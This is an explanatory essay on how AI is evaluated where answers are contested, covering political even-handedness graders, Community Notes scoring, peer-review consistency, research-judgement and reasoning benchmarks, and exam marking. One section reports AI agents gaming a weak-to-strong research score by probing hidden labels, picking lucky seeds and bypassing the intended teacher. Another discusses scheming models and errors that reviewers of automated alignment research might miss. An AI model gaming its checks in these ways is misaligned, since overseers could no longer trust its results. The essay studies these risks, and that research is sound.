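Symmetry is a poor standard when the evidence strongly favors one side. Suppose a model gets two prompts, one to evaluate the evidence that childhood vaccines cause autism and one to evaluate the evidence that they don't. Large studies have found no link, so an accurate model would offer much stronger evidence in the second reply. Anthropic's grader checks for similar strength of evidence on both sides, so it could score the accurate model lower than one that made the two cases look equal.

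OpenAI and Anthropic both limit the topics on which a model must treat opposing views evenly. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only in areas where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", and lets a model disagree with a user about facts. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* says users can change how ChatGPT communicates facts but not the facts themselves. Anthropic requires factual accuracy on every topic, and wants a model to present several perspectives only where there is no empirical or moral consensus.

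This is a reasonable answer, but someone has to list the open questions before the test begins. The model has to give balanced answers on the listed topics and may take a side on others. The even-handedness score can't be used to check whether the developer chose the right topics. When the dispute is about facts, the developer can at least look at the research.

Moral consensus is a weaker guide. Americans had no consensus about slavery in 1850, so a chatbot built then to Anthropic's standard would have presented both sides. A moral realist would call that reply balanced and badly wrong. The developer could answer that nobody has a reliable way to tell which of today's disputes are like that one, and that a company whose product reaches a billion people should be slow to impose its guesses. That is a good argument for a policy of balance, but it doesn't make the balanced reply correct.

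### What US agencies require of vendors

The US government has written a version of this standard into its contracts. President Trump signed an executive order in July 2025, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It allows agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles:

- Truth-seeking: the model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
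- Ideological neutrality: the model doesn't manipulate replies in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements, unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

Some of the order's examples of bias are easy to check. One image generator changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers, and this can be checked against historical records. But the order's definition of DEI also includes the use of concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias. People disagree about how far these exist and how much they explain, and part of that disagreement is empirical. A vendor can't tell from the two principles alone whether an official would consider a reply that discusses these concepts to be accurate or dogma.

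In practice, vendors mostly have to supply documents. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House's budget office, tells agencies to request an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and test results, guidance for users, and a way for users to report replies that violate the principles. An agency that wants more can ask for the instructions a vendor gives its model or for the results of bias tests. The memo gives prompt pairs on political topics as an example of such a test but sets no passing score. The order also lets vendors meet the neutrality principle's openness requirement by disclosing the ideological judgements they have built into the model. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

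Agencies' wording has since diverged. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, published a draft contract clause in March 2026 that repeated the phrase about DEI. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that a June revision dropped the phrase but kept the two principles. The final clause took effect on 19 October. According to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), it mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately and objectively.

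The GSA can still test a model for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses, and can suspend the model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, even though the government decides how to test for it. One day after this clause took effect, the Pentagon sent its buyers a memo with template contract language based on the original two principles. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that compliance is mandatory under the memo, but each part of the department can adapt the language. A company selling the same model to the GSA and the Pentagon could therefore be held to two definitions of what it has promised.

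### Notes that both sides accept

The social network X uses agreement between opponents as its target. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them "helpful" (1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0). A simple average would favour whichever side had more raters, so X's algorithm predicts each rating like this:

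predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is how high ratings run overall, i_u is how generous rater u is, and i_n is how well note n does with raters in general. The numbers f_u and f_n stand for the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign, meaning the rater and note lean the same way, and lowers it when they have opposite signs. Whether everyone on X sees the note depends only on i_n, which has to reach about 0.40.

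Suppose μ is 0.4, every rater is equally generous (i_u = 0), and raters have a viewpoint of either +1 or −1. Two notes get 100 ratings each.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters with viewpoint +1 | 90, all say "helpful" | 50, of whom 45 say "helpful" |
| Raters with viewpoint −1 | 10, all say "not helpful" | 50, of whom 45 say "helpful" |
| Average rating | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Note's viewpoint, f_n | 0.5 | 0 |
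| Note's own term, i_n | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Shown on X | no | yes |

For note A, the model predicts 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for one side and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for the other, which fits the ratings exactly. The note's viewpoint accounts for most of its popularity, so little remains for its own term to explain. Another thousand admirers from the same side wouldn't change this. Note B has the same average but no viewpoint, so its own term accounts for all of its popularity.

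The algorithm fits all the terms together, without using political labels, so that its predictions come as close as possible to the actual ratings. People who regularly disagree end up with viewpoints of opposite sign. Li and Bakker (2026) note in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the resulting scale closely follows political ideology. One number per person can capture only the main divide, so a note could appeal to both left and right and still offend people of one religion or region.

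The algorithm also pulls each note's own term towards zero, and a note needs enough ratings to overcome this. If the pull had the weight of two extra ratings at zero, a note whose term would otherwise be 0.5 would reach only 0.5 × 5/7 = 0.36 after five ratings and 0.5 × 10/12 = 0.42 after ten. This keeps X from showing a note based on only a few early ratings, but it also delays good notes.

Dawid and Skene's method for combining diagnoses treats a reader's diagnosis as an error when it differs from the inferred label. Community Notes instead attributes part of the disagreement to viewpoint and sets that part aside. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that it then gives all raters equal influence, so a careless rater counts as much as a careful one.

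### How well the notes work

This rule would show a false note that both sides like and hide a true one that one side resents. The notes that do appear seem to be accurate, at least on COVID-19 vaccines. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Allen and colleagues that found 97% of the notes it examined on that subject entirely accurate. It also cites a study by Slaughter and colleagues in which reposts of a misleading post fell by 46% after a note appeared on it.

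The 97% figure doesn't show how many accurate notes X left hidden. In June 2026, about 10% of human-written notes with enough ratings to judge were rated "helpful" and 9% "not helpful". The remaining four-fifths received neither rating. Some were probably poor or unnecessary, but the rule must also hide true notes on subjects where one side won't accept the correction, which may be where readers most need one. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) confirms the common complaint that notes appear too late, and reports that X began testing a new way of scoring them in November 2025.

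X has let AI systems propose Community Notes since September 2025, but human raters still decide which ones appear. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes for X's owner, built the most productive system. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those shown, and its notes took up only 22% of raters' effort. The total number of notes shown per day, from people and AI combined, has grown by 86% since AI systems began proposing them. Human writers still matter for coverage, since 30% of the posts with a displayed note had no AI proposal.

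The AI writer succeeds partly by choosing its subjects. One model predicts which posts will end up with a displayed note and passes only 17% of the posts in the largest feed. Another uses early ratings to delete notes that seem likely to fail. This filtering saves volunteers' time, but a system built to win agreement may learn to avoid subjects on which people rarely agree. Miller and colleagues judged the notes by whether raters approved them and didn't separately check their accuracy, so their results can't show whether the AI writes more accurate notes or more agreeable ones.

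Li and Bakker, at MIT, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human notes. But X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so the AI notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings (a median of 22, compared with 51). In an analysis of individual ratings, the AI notes scored higher. On a scale from 0 to 1, their advantage was about 0.10 among politically neutral raters and almost as large among left-leaning ones, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones.

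To remove the effect of timing, Li and Bakker also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes again scored higher on average, 0.21 against 0.18, but the difference in how many would have appeared on X wasn't statistically significant. The AI notes had the clearest advantage on health and conspiracy theories, where a writer can cite authoritative sources, and little or none on posts about AI-generated content.

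### Three forms of pluralism

Community Notes looks for one text that people on opposing sides can accept. An AI system could instead preserve their differences, and *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways to do this. Suppose 30% of a country's adults want to lower the voting age to 16, 60% don't, and 10% are unsure.

An "Overton pluralistic" model gives every reasonable answer in a single reply, so it would present the main arguments for and against. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies the public will consider at a given time. An evaluator would list the reasonable answers and check how many the reply covers. OpenAI's penalty for asymmetric coverage comes close to this. The list is difficult to draw up because Sorensen and colleagues allow an answer to count as reasonable if a large part of the population accepts it,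 a test that some terrible views have passed.

A "steerable" model adopts the view the user asks for. If asked to answer as a supporter of votes at 16, it should argue as that supporter would. Anthropic's paired prompts partly test this by checking whether a model argues equally well for either side. Steerability suits someone who agrees with MacFarlane, because the user supplies the standpoint. It needs limits on factual questions, where a model can explain what a flat-earther believes but shouldn't give that belief as its own answer.

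A "distributional" model gives each answer about as often as the population does. Asked the question 100 times, it would answer yes about 30 times, no about 60 times and "unsure" about 10 times. An evaluator can score it with the Manhattan distance, as in the competitions on offensive language. A model that always answered no would be at a distance of 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.8 from the population, even though it gave the most popular answer every time. A distributional model is useful for simulating an opinion poll, but it would be a strange source of advice, since two people who asked the same question could get opposite answers by chance.

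The evaluator also has to choose the population. A model that matched American opinion on the voting age could be far from opinion in Austria, where 16-year-olds can vote. Sorensen and colleagues found evidence that training models to be helpful and harmless can reduce this kind of pluralism. After such training, the models in their experiments tended to concentrate on fewer answers and matched human survey responses less well than before.

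## Research judgement: proposals, papers and arguments

People who judge research usually have to make a choice, whereas a chatbot can present both sides of a dispute about the voting age and leave the choice to the reader. A conference accepts or rejects a paper, and a laboratory that funds one project has less money for the next. These judgements depend partly on facts, such as whether a proof is valid, and partly on how much the result matters.

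NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, has twice tested how much its choice of papers depends on who does the choosing. In 2014 and 2021, its organisers picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the first experiment as the conference's chairs, revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

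| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that went to two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share with split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. That is better than chance, but not by a wide margin. If the 2021 committees had accepted papers at random at the same overall rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1% of the papers, compared with the actual 23.0%. The 23.0% slightly understates the disagreement because it counts 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those, the committees disagreed on 26.6%.

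The two committees agreed even less about the best papers. One picked 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only 3 papers were picked by both. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would probably be more arbitrary.

### Why the committees disagreed

Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score into three parts: a quality that all the paper's reviewers see (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general generosity (0.24), and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper (1.27). Once generosity is removed, about half of the remaining variation is personal opinion. Cortes and Lawrence describe this half as subjective, but it must include mistakes as well as differences in taste, since a reviewer who misunderstands a proof may also score the paper differently from the others.

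The 2021 organisers investigated the causes of disagreement by showing the senior reviewers of disputed papers what the other committee had written. They received answers about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the answers, the reviewer said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45% the reviewer stood by the original decision, and in 7% the reviewer thought the other committee had been right. Sometimes one committee had clearly made a mistake by missing a serious problem that the other had found, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work.

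Better reading wouldn't remove all of the disagreement. Co-authors presumably understand their own papers, but when the organisers asked them in a separate survey to rank the papers they had written together, they disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time.

Agreement wouldn't have shown that the committees were right, either. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that both accept the papers with the most references, and so agree perfectly while choosing badly. Cortes and Lawrence also argue that if a conference is bound to make mistakes, it may be better for the mistakes to vary, because consistent ones would keep shutting out the same kind of paper.

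As an outside check, they compared the 2014 scores with citations seven years later. The scores had no significant correlation with citations among accepted papers (0.05) and a weak one among the rejected papers they could trace (0.22). They infer that reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones. The low correlation among accepted papers may partly reflect their narrow range of scores, since all of them scored fairly high. Citations also measure attention as much as merit. Still, one rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

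### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

A proposal is harder to judge than a paper because there are no results yet. For TASTE, the test of research judgement mentioned at the start, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated them.

Four researchers read each set of three proposals. They scored every proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their differences in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked each researcher's preferences against the scores of the other pair, who had not discussed the proposals with that researcher.

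| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Overall agreement fell slightly after discussion, and confidence alone helped only a little. Agreement was clearly above chance only among researchers who were strongly confident after a discussion. The 68% is based on about 60 comparisons, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower.

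Partners giving in to each other can't explain the rise, because each pair's scores were always compared with the other pair's. Averaging out two people's errors doesn't fully explain it either, because agreement was 57% when Baig and colleagues averaged the partners' original scores instead.

The final test used only pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. A pair could include proposals written for different questions, but no proposal could appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. Other ways of choosing which pairs to remove to meet the limit on repeats gave between 70% and 82%. Without the four most repeated proposals, agreement was about 70%.

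The best of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the researcher's preference 60% of the time. Guessing at random on each pair would score at least that high about 4% of the time, so with 19 models the top score could be luck. However, Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it was allowed more reasoning, and improved by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

The models seem to have struggled partly because their priorities differed. They tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although raters were instructed to judge the proposals on their merits. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding it raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 points.

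There is a similar gap for novelty. Baig and colleagues asked the same five models which proposal in each pair was more novel. The answers predicted the researchers' preferences moderately well, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.51, but were only weakly related to the models' own preferences. The models could apparently recognise something the researchers valued, but they gave it almost no weight.

### Which disagreements were mistakes

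Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause, so the shares are approximate. They still indicate how common each kind of disagreement described at the start was.

| Main cause | Share | Was someone mistaken? |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Yes, and a second reading shows it |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% | Yes, and the other can point to it |
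| Both found the text confusing | 6% | The proposal is at fault |
| It was unclear how well the proposal answered the question | 5% | The question or the instructions may be at fault |
| They had different factual expectations | 23% | Probably, but only an experiment could show who |
| They weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently | 21% | Not necessarily |
| Other | 19% | Unknown |

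About a quarter of the disagreements (the first two rows) came from errors that a conversation could correct immediately. Roughly another quarter depended on predictions, which have right answers, but the researchers had to choose between the proposals before anyone could know those answers.

Disagreements are harder to classify when researchers weigh the same considerations differently. In one discussion between two researchers, one preferred a proposal to look for detectable traces of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. That researcher thought it seemed a simple and necessary first step, while the other found it unoriginal. Each understood the other's reasons, and both kept their rankings. If both wanted to make AI safer, they might partly have disagreed about whether simple first steps lead to more progress than original ideas do. That is a factual question,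 but nobody has the evidence to settle it.

### What a filter for agreement leaves out

The filter made TASTE's labels more reliable by dropping the hardest choices. A research manager needs little help choosing between a proposal rated 5 and one rated 2. Choosing between two proposals rated 3 is difficult, and the test contains no such pairs. A model could therefore do well on TASTE and still be useless for the decisions where its users would most want advice.

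The filter also made the labels depend on fewer researchers. Two of the ten supplied 65 of the 92 final labels, and four supplied none. Those two reported strong confidence more often or spread their scores more widely, which does not necessarily make them better judges. On 16 pairs, the label stayed the same even though most of the other researchers' scores favoured the opposite proposal.

All ten came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, so an assumption common in those places would look like agreement. To find out whether the preferred proposals were better, someone would have to carry out many of both kinds and compare the results.

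Results can be even more misleading without any filter. In a side experiment, researchers compared the AI system's proposals with rewritten versions of human ones, and each kind won about half the time. But the researchers also agreed with each other only about half the time, as they would have by tossing coins, so the even split is weak evidence that AI had caught up with people. Baig and colleagues attributed the result mostly to noise.

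### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Philosophers have never settled whether utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that does the most good overall, is correct, but they often agree on whether a particular objection to it is serious or misses the point. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) use this kind of agreement in place of a known answer. Their dataset, LMCA, contains short texts that each defend a position, along with critiques of those texts. Experts rate each critique, and a model has to predict the ratings.

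The experts score a critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities. Centrality is how much the position depends on the claims the critique attacks, and strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Multiplying the two gives the share of the position that the critique refutes.

Suppose a text's argument is that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would establish Z. Z then has a 75% chance. Refuting X would cut this to 50%, a loss of one third, so a critique of X has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique only halves the chance of X, its strength is 0.5, and centrality times strength is 1/6. This matches the effect on Z, whose chance falls by one sixth, from 75% to 62.5%.

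One of the texts in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers think is impossible:

1. Aunt Dahlia thinks that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. Whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. The premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia thinks, so someone could accept it and still believe she is wrong about Bertie. According to another critique, the hidden "ought" is in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same experts gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9 because it mistook a report of a moral belief for a moral claim.

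The experts could agree on these scores without deciding whether moral conclusions can ever follow from facts. The same thing happened in a larger check, where four to six people separately rated up to 52 critiques and then discussed them for seven or eight hours. Cooper and colleagues told the raters to change a score only if a reason persuaded them, not because they were outnumbered. Large disagreements remained over only three critiques. In at least one case, the raters largely agreed on a critique's strength but disagreed about whether its conclusion was true.

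Opinions about the conclusion can still affect the ratings. One text argues that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. A critique of it compares a person born without legs to one whose legs the government removed at birth, and argues that it is odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Four experts gave this critique overall scores from 0.35 to 0.78. There is no error to point to, since the critique works only on readers who share the intuition.

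Most of the hard disagreements arose because the raters had read a text or a critique differently, or couldn't agree on how much background knowledge to assume. HealthBench's physicians also disagreed more often when information was missing from a conversation.

LMCA has since grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 texts (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*). Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques. The dataset has 2,140 ratings, so at most 679 critiques can have a second rating. A model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts', as Epoch AI explains. Because Cooper rated nearly every critique, the score in practice mostly measures agreement with one careful person.

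### Consistency without an answer key

Some mistakes are visible even when nobody knows the answer. Suppose someone asks a model how likely it is that people have free will, and it says 40%. Asked separately how likely it is that people have free will and that some of them deserve punishment, it says 50%. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because the second claim can't be true unless the first is:

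P(A) ≥ P(A and B)

Cooper and colleagues built a second benchmark, ACCoRD, from tests like this one. Software generated nearly 14,000 tests of 18 types, and the researchers checked and approved the 567 that count towards a model's score. The model has to give probabilities in some tests and rank options in others.

A consistent model can still be wrong. If a model gives a 90% chance that the sun goes round the earth, and an 80% chance that the sun and the moon both do, its answers are consistent. No consistency test can detect a false account that doesn't contradict itself. Inconsistency is therefore a reason to distrust a model's reasoning on a topic, but consistency is only weak evidence that the reasoning is sound.

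A third benchmark, DTBench, avoids the contested questions. It covers decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, and focuses on situations in which someone can predict the choice in advance. In the best-known case, Newcomb's problem, a player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected the player to take that box alone.

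Philosophers disagree about whether to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so questions about a model's own attitude don't count towards the score, according to Epoch AI. Two experts checked the answers to the 407 questions that do count. One could ask, for example, what a particular theory recommends in the problem. That question has a correct answer even if the theory is wrong. Guessing would score 40%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 98%.

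The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines the three benchmarks. LMCA makes up 60% of it, and the other two 20% each. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between raters that the best possible judge would score about 85 on LMCA, and they put the ceiling for each of the others at about 100:

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

In August 2026 the top model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. Scores had been rising steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected models to approach the LMCA ceiling in about a year. A score of 91 would show that a model rates arguments much as these experts do and rarely contradicts itself, but the model could still be wrong about free will.

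### A research problem with a score

For some research questions, a number determines which attempt was better. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents one such question: how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker model that makes mistakes. This stands in for a problem people may face if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

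The score is called the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (result − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher gets 60% of answers right and the strong model would get 80% after training on correct labels, a method that reaches 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods, and their best result was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, using a total of 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison wasn't quite like-for-like, because the agents were free to invent methods while the researchers were tuning existing ones, but the difference is very large.

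The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies is better, and people often disagree about that. It became a well-defined research problem only because Wen and colleagues treated the recorded preferences as correct. The agents could then compete on a fixed measure, even if not everyone would share each preference.

Agents can also game a fixed numerical measure. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and some discovered that they could work out a hidden label by changing a single answer and seeing whether the score went up. Others trained many copies of a model that differed only in their random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. In a version of the task about computer programs, agents simply ran the programs to see if they worked, so they didn't need the weak teacher. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they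 blocked some, the agents found others.

Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' methods on new kinds of data. The best one worked on both mathematics and coding, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on coding. They also adapted one of the top methods to a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the systems Anthropic uses to train its products. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise, although they suspect they hadn't adapted the method well. The 0.97 is a solid result on the original test, but it is harder to establish whether the agents found a generally useful method.

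The experiment also bears on how much research judgement matters. Wen and colleagues point out that an elegant-looking method can lose to a simple one. When a reliable score takes only a few hours to get, a laboratory can try hundreds of ideas, and predicting which will work hardly matters. The judgement that TASTE measures is most useful when a project takes months or when no score shows whether it succeeded.

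### Whether anyone would notice the errors

AI companies hope to use agents for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Bowkis and colleagues think this could go badly wrong even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents does the research needed to show that the next one is safe. The plan has to end in an estimate of how likely the new model is to be scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a goal of its own.

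Some of the work behind that estimate is crisp, but someone also has to judge how much a model's answers on an honesty test reveal about its behaviour in the world. Bowkis and colleagues expect human judgement to be systematically flawed on fuzzy tasks like this one.

Training agents to satisfy human reviewers could make the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose an agent makes 100 kinds of mistake and reviewers can recognise 80. Training on the reviewers' verdicts might eliminate those 80, and the reviewers would then find nothing wrong although 20 kinds remained. Agents may also make mistakes that wouldn't occur to a person. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals to a model that it is being tested.

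Even correct studies can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten papers each suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million. But if they all rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are misleading is at least 10%, about a million times higher. Papers by copies of the same AI model are especially likely to share assumptions, and reviewers may not know what those assumptions are.

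Science usually recovers from errors like these because later experiments expose them, as they did with the aether. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment research can wait for such experiments, since the one that exposes a mistake might be the release of a dangerous system. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, compares the problem to drug testing, where giving a drug to patients is informative but dangerous and testing it in a dish is safe but may mislead. Mistakes are easier to correct in research on making AI more capable, because a bad idea eventually leads to a poor benchmark score and does little harm before then.

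Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful. The essay sorts research by how people evaluate it:

- In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a score improved, as with the weak-to-strong agents.
- In normal science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data or a proof is correct.
- In conceptual research, such as philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, they mostly have to think about it.

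Carlsmith believes much alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of judging. Agents could do much of this work, including experiments on how to supervise AI systems and detect scheming. Better supervision would then make it safer to automate the conceptual part of alignment research. Companies that want to automate other kinds of science will run into similar evaluation problems, so they will have commercial reasons to help solve them. Carlsmith also thinks the plan could plausibly fail because of poor evaluation, scheming models, or too little time and money.

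The two sides differ mainly over how far empirical work can be separated from the judgements around it. Carlsmith's second category covers whether an experiment was sound, but someone still has to decide what a sound experiment on today's models implies about a more capable one. Bowkis and colleagues are right that a crisp experiment doesn't make this step crisp. In the NeurIPS experiments, committees of experts sometimes missed incorrect proofs, which also suggests some caution about people's record in normal science. That record may depend less on reviewers than on the years of later work that corrects their mistakes.

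Experiments could partly address this disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends, so that the evaluators know the answers but the agents can't. They also suggest having non-experts supervise agents on work that experts can check. Either test would measure how many errors reviewers miss and whether a new method of supervision catches more. Because both tests use questions that someone has already answered, researchers would still have to judge how well the results apply to questions that nobody has answered.

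## What fixes the answer in each case, and how far "STEM" predicts it

The seven kinds of task don't fit neatly into the two groups that people often use for work AI systems might take over: STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), where answers are right or wrong, and contested subjects, where people have opinions.

| Task | What fixes the answer | Who can verify it | Agreement found | Usual evaluation target |
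|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science questions | A formal check, or a fact about the world | Anyone with a proof checker; otherwise specialists | No dispute over whether a formal proof passes; experts disputed about 18% of one exam's chemistry and biology answers | Formal statement or answer key |
| Software | What the program does, and what its maintainers want | Tests for behaviour, maintainers for the rest | Maintainers accepted 68% of changes their projects had already merged | Tests |
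| Medical images | The patient's condition | A biopsy or later outcome, for some patients | Pathologists matched an expert panel on 75% of biopsies, but only 48% for atypia | Panel diagnosis, biopsy or follow-up |
| Professional work and health advice | Expert judgement of what serves the client or patient | Professionals in the same field | 71% for professional work, 77.5% for health advice | Win rate or rubric |
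| Offensive language | Readers' values and reactions | Each reader, for themselves | Expert and crowd labels differed on 34% of chatbot conversations | Majority label or distribution of answers |
| Political and moral questions | Evidence for the factual parts; philosophers dispute the rest | Researchers, for the factual parts only | 85% on whether paired replies were even-handed | Even-handedness, or approval from opposing sides |
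| Research judgement | Later results, and how much they matter | Later researchers, often after years | Two committees split on 23% of conference papers | Expert preferences |

The percentages aren't comparable across rows, because chance agreement and item difficulty differ. The table's highest agreement between people is the 85% for political questions, but those graders only judged whether a model had treated two sides alike. An evaluator can get high agreement on a contested subject by asking graders a different question from the one people dispute.

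Research judgement fits the usual division between STEM and other work worst. The proposals and papers in those studies were technical, yet agreement between conference committees (kappa 0.34) was about the same as agreement between physicians on health advice (0.36).

### One measure across 19 school subjects

School exams allow a better comparison because Ofqual, England's exams regulator, has applied one measure to many subjects. In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira used summer 2017 marks on 453 exam papers for qualifications that pupils usually take between 16 and 18.

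Before marking starts, senior examiners choose some pupils' answers and settle on a "definitive" mark for each. The exam board mixes these answers into the ordinary examiners' queues, typically about one answer in 20, without identifying them. Rhead and colleagues measured how far examiners' marks differed from the definitive ones on each question and combined the differences over a whole exam. They then calculated the probability that a candidate gets the grade the definitive marks would give.

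Suppose a grade covers 10 marks, and examiners' totals scatter around the definitive total with a standard deviation of 4. A candidate in the middle of the grade gets the definitive grade 79% of the time, and one on its lower boundary only about half the time. If candidates are spread evenly across the grade, the average is 68%. With the same marking but grades 20 marks wide, the average would be 84%. A low average can come from narrow grades as well as inconsistent examiners.

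For whole qualifications, which usually combine several papers, the probability of receiving the definitive grade ranged from 0.96 for one in mathematics to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. In every qualification, candidates had a better than 95% chance of being within one grade of the definitive one. The averages for single papers are lower. Those below are calculated from thresholds that Rhead and colleagues set 0.05 below each subject's average.

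| Subject | Papers | Average probability of the definitive grade |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 0.88 |
| Chemistry | 37 | 0.86 |
| Physics | 45 | 0.81 |
| Spanish | 14 | 0.78 |
| French | 14 | 0.74 |
| Computer science | 6 | 0.66 |
| Psychology | 15 | 0.64 |
| History | 64 | 0.51 |
| English literature | 27 | 0.51 |
| English language and literature | 11 | 0.45 |

STEM predicts a good deal here. The five STEM subjects in the study average about 0.80, and the subjects outside STEM and modern languages average about 0.56. But French, German and Spanish average 0.77, and all three score above computer science. The languages were even higher in an earlier round of Ofqual's figures. Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* reports probabilities above 85% for French, Spanish and physics, against just over 62% for history.

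French papers also differ from one another about three times as much as physics papers (standard deviations of roughly 0.18 and 0.06), presumably because some language papers consist mostly of short comprehension questions and others of extended writing. Rhead and colleagues note that examiners mark long answers less consistently than short, objective ones.

All these figures depend on the assumption that the senior examiner's mark is correct. When most examiners give some other mark, the definitive mark may be wrong. Two marks may also both be defensible, but exam boards record only one as definitive, so an examiner who gives the other counts as inaccurate. Rhead and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities would be higher if every legitimate mark counted as correct.

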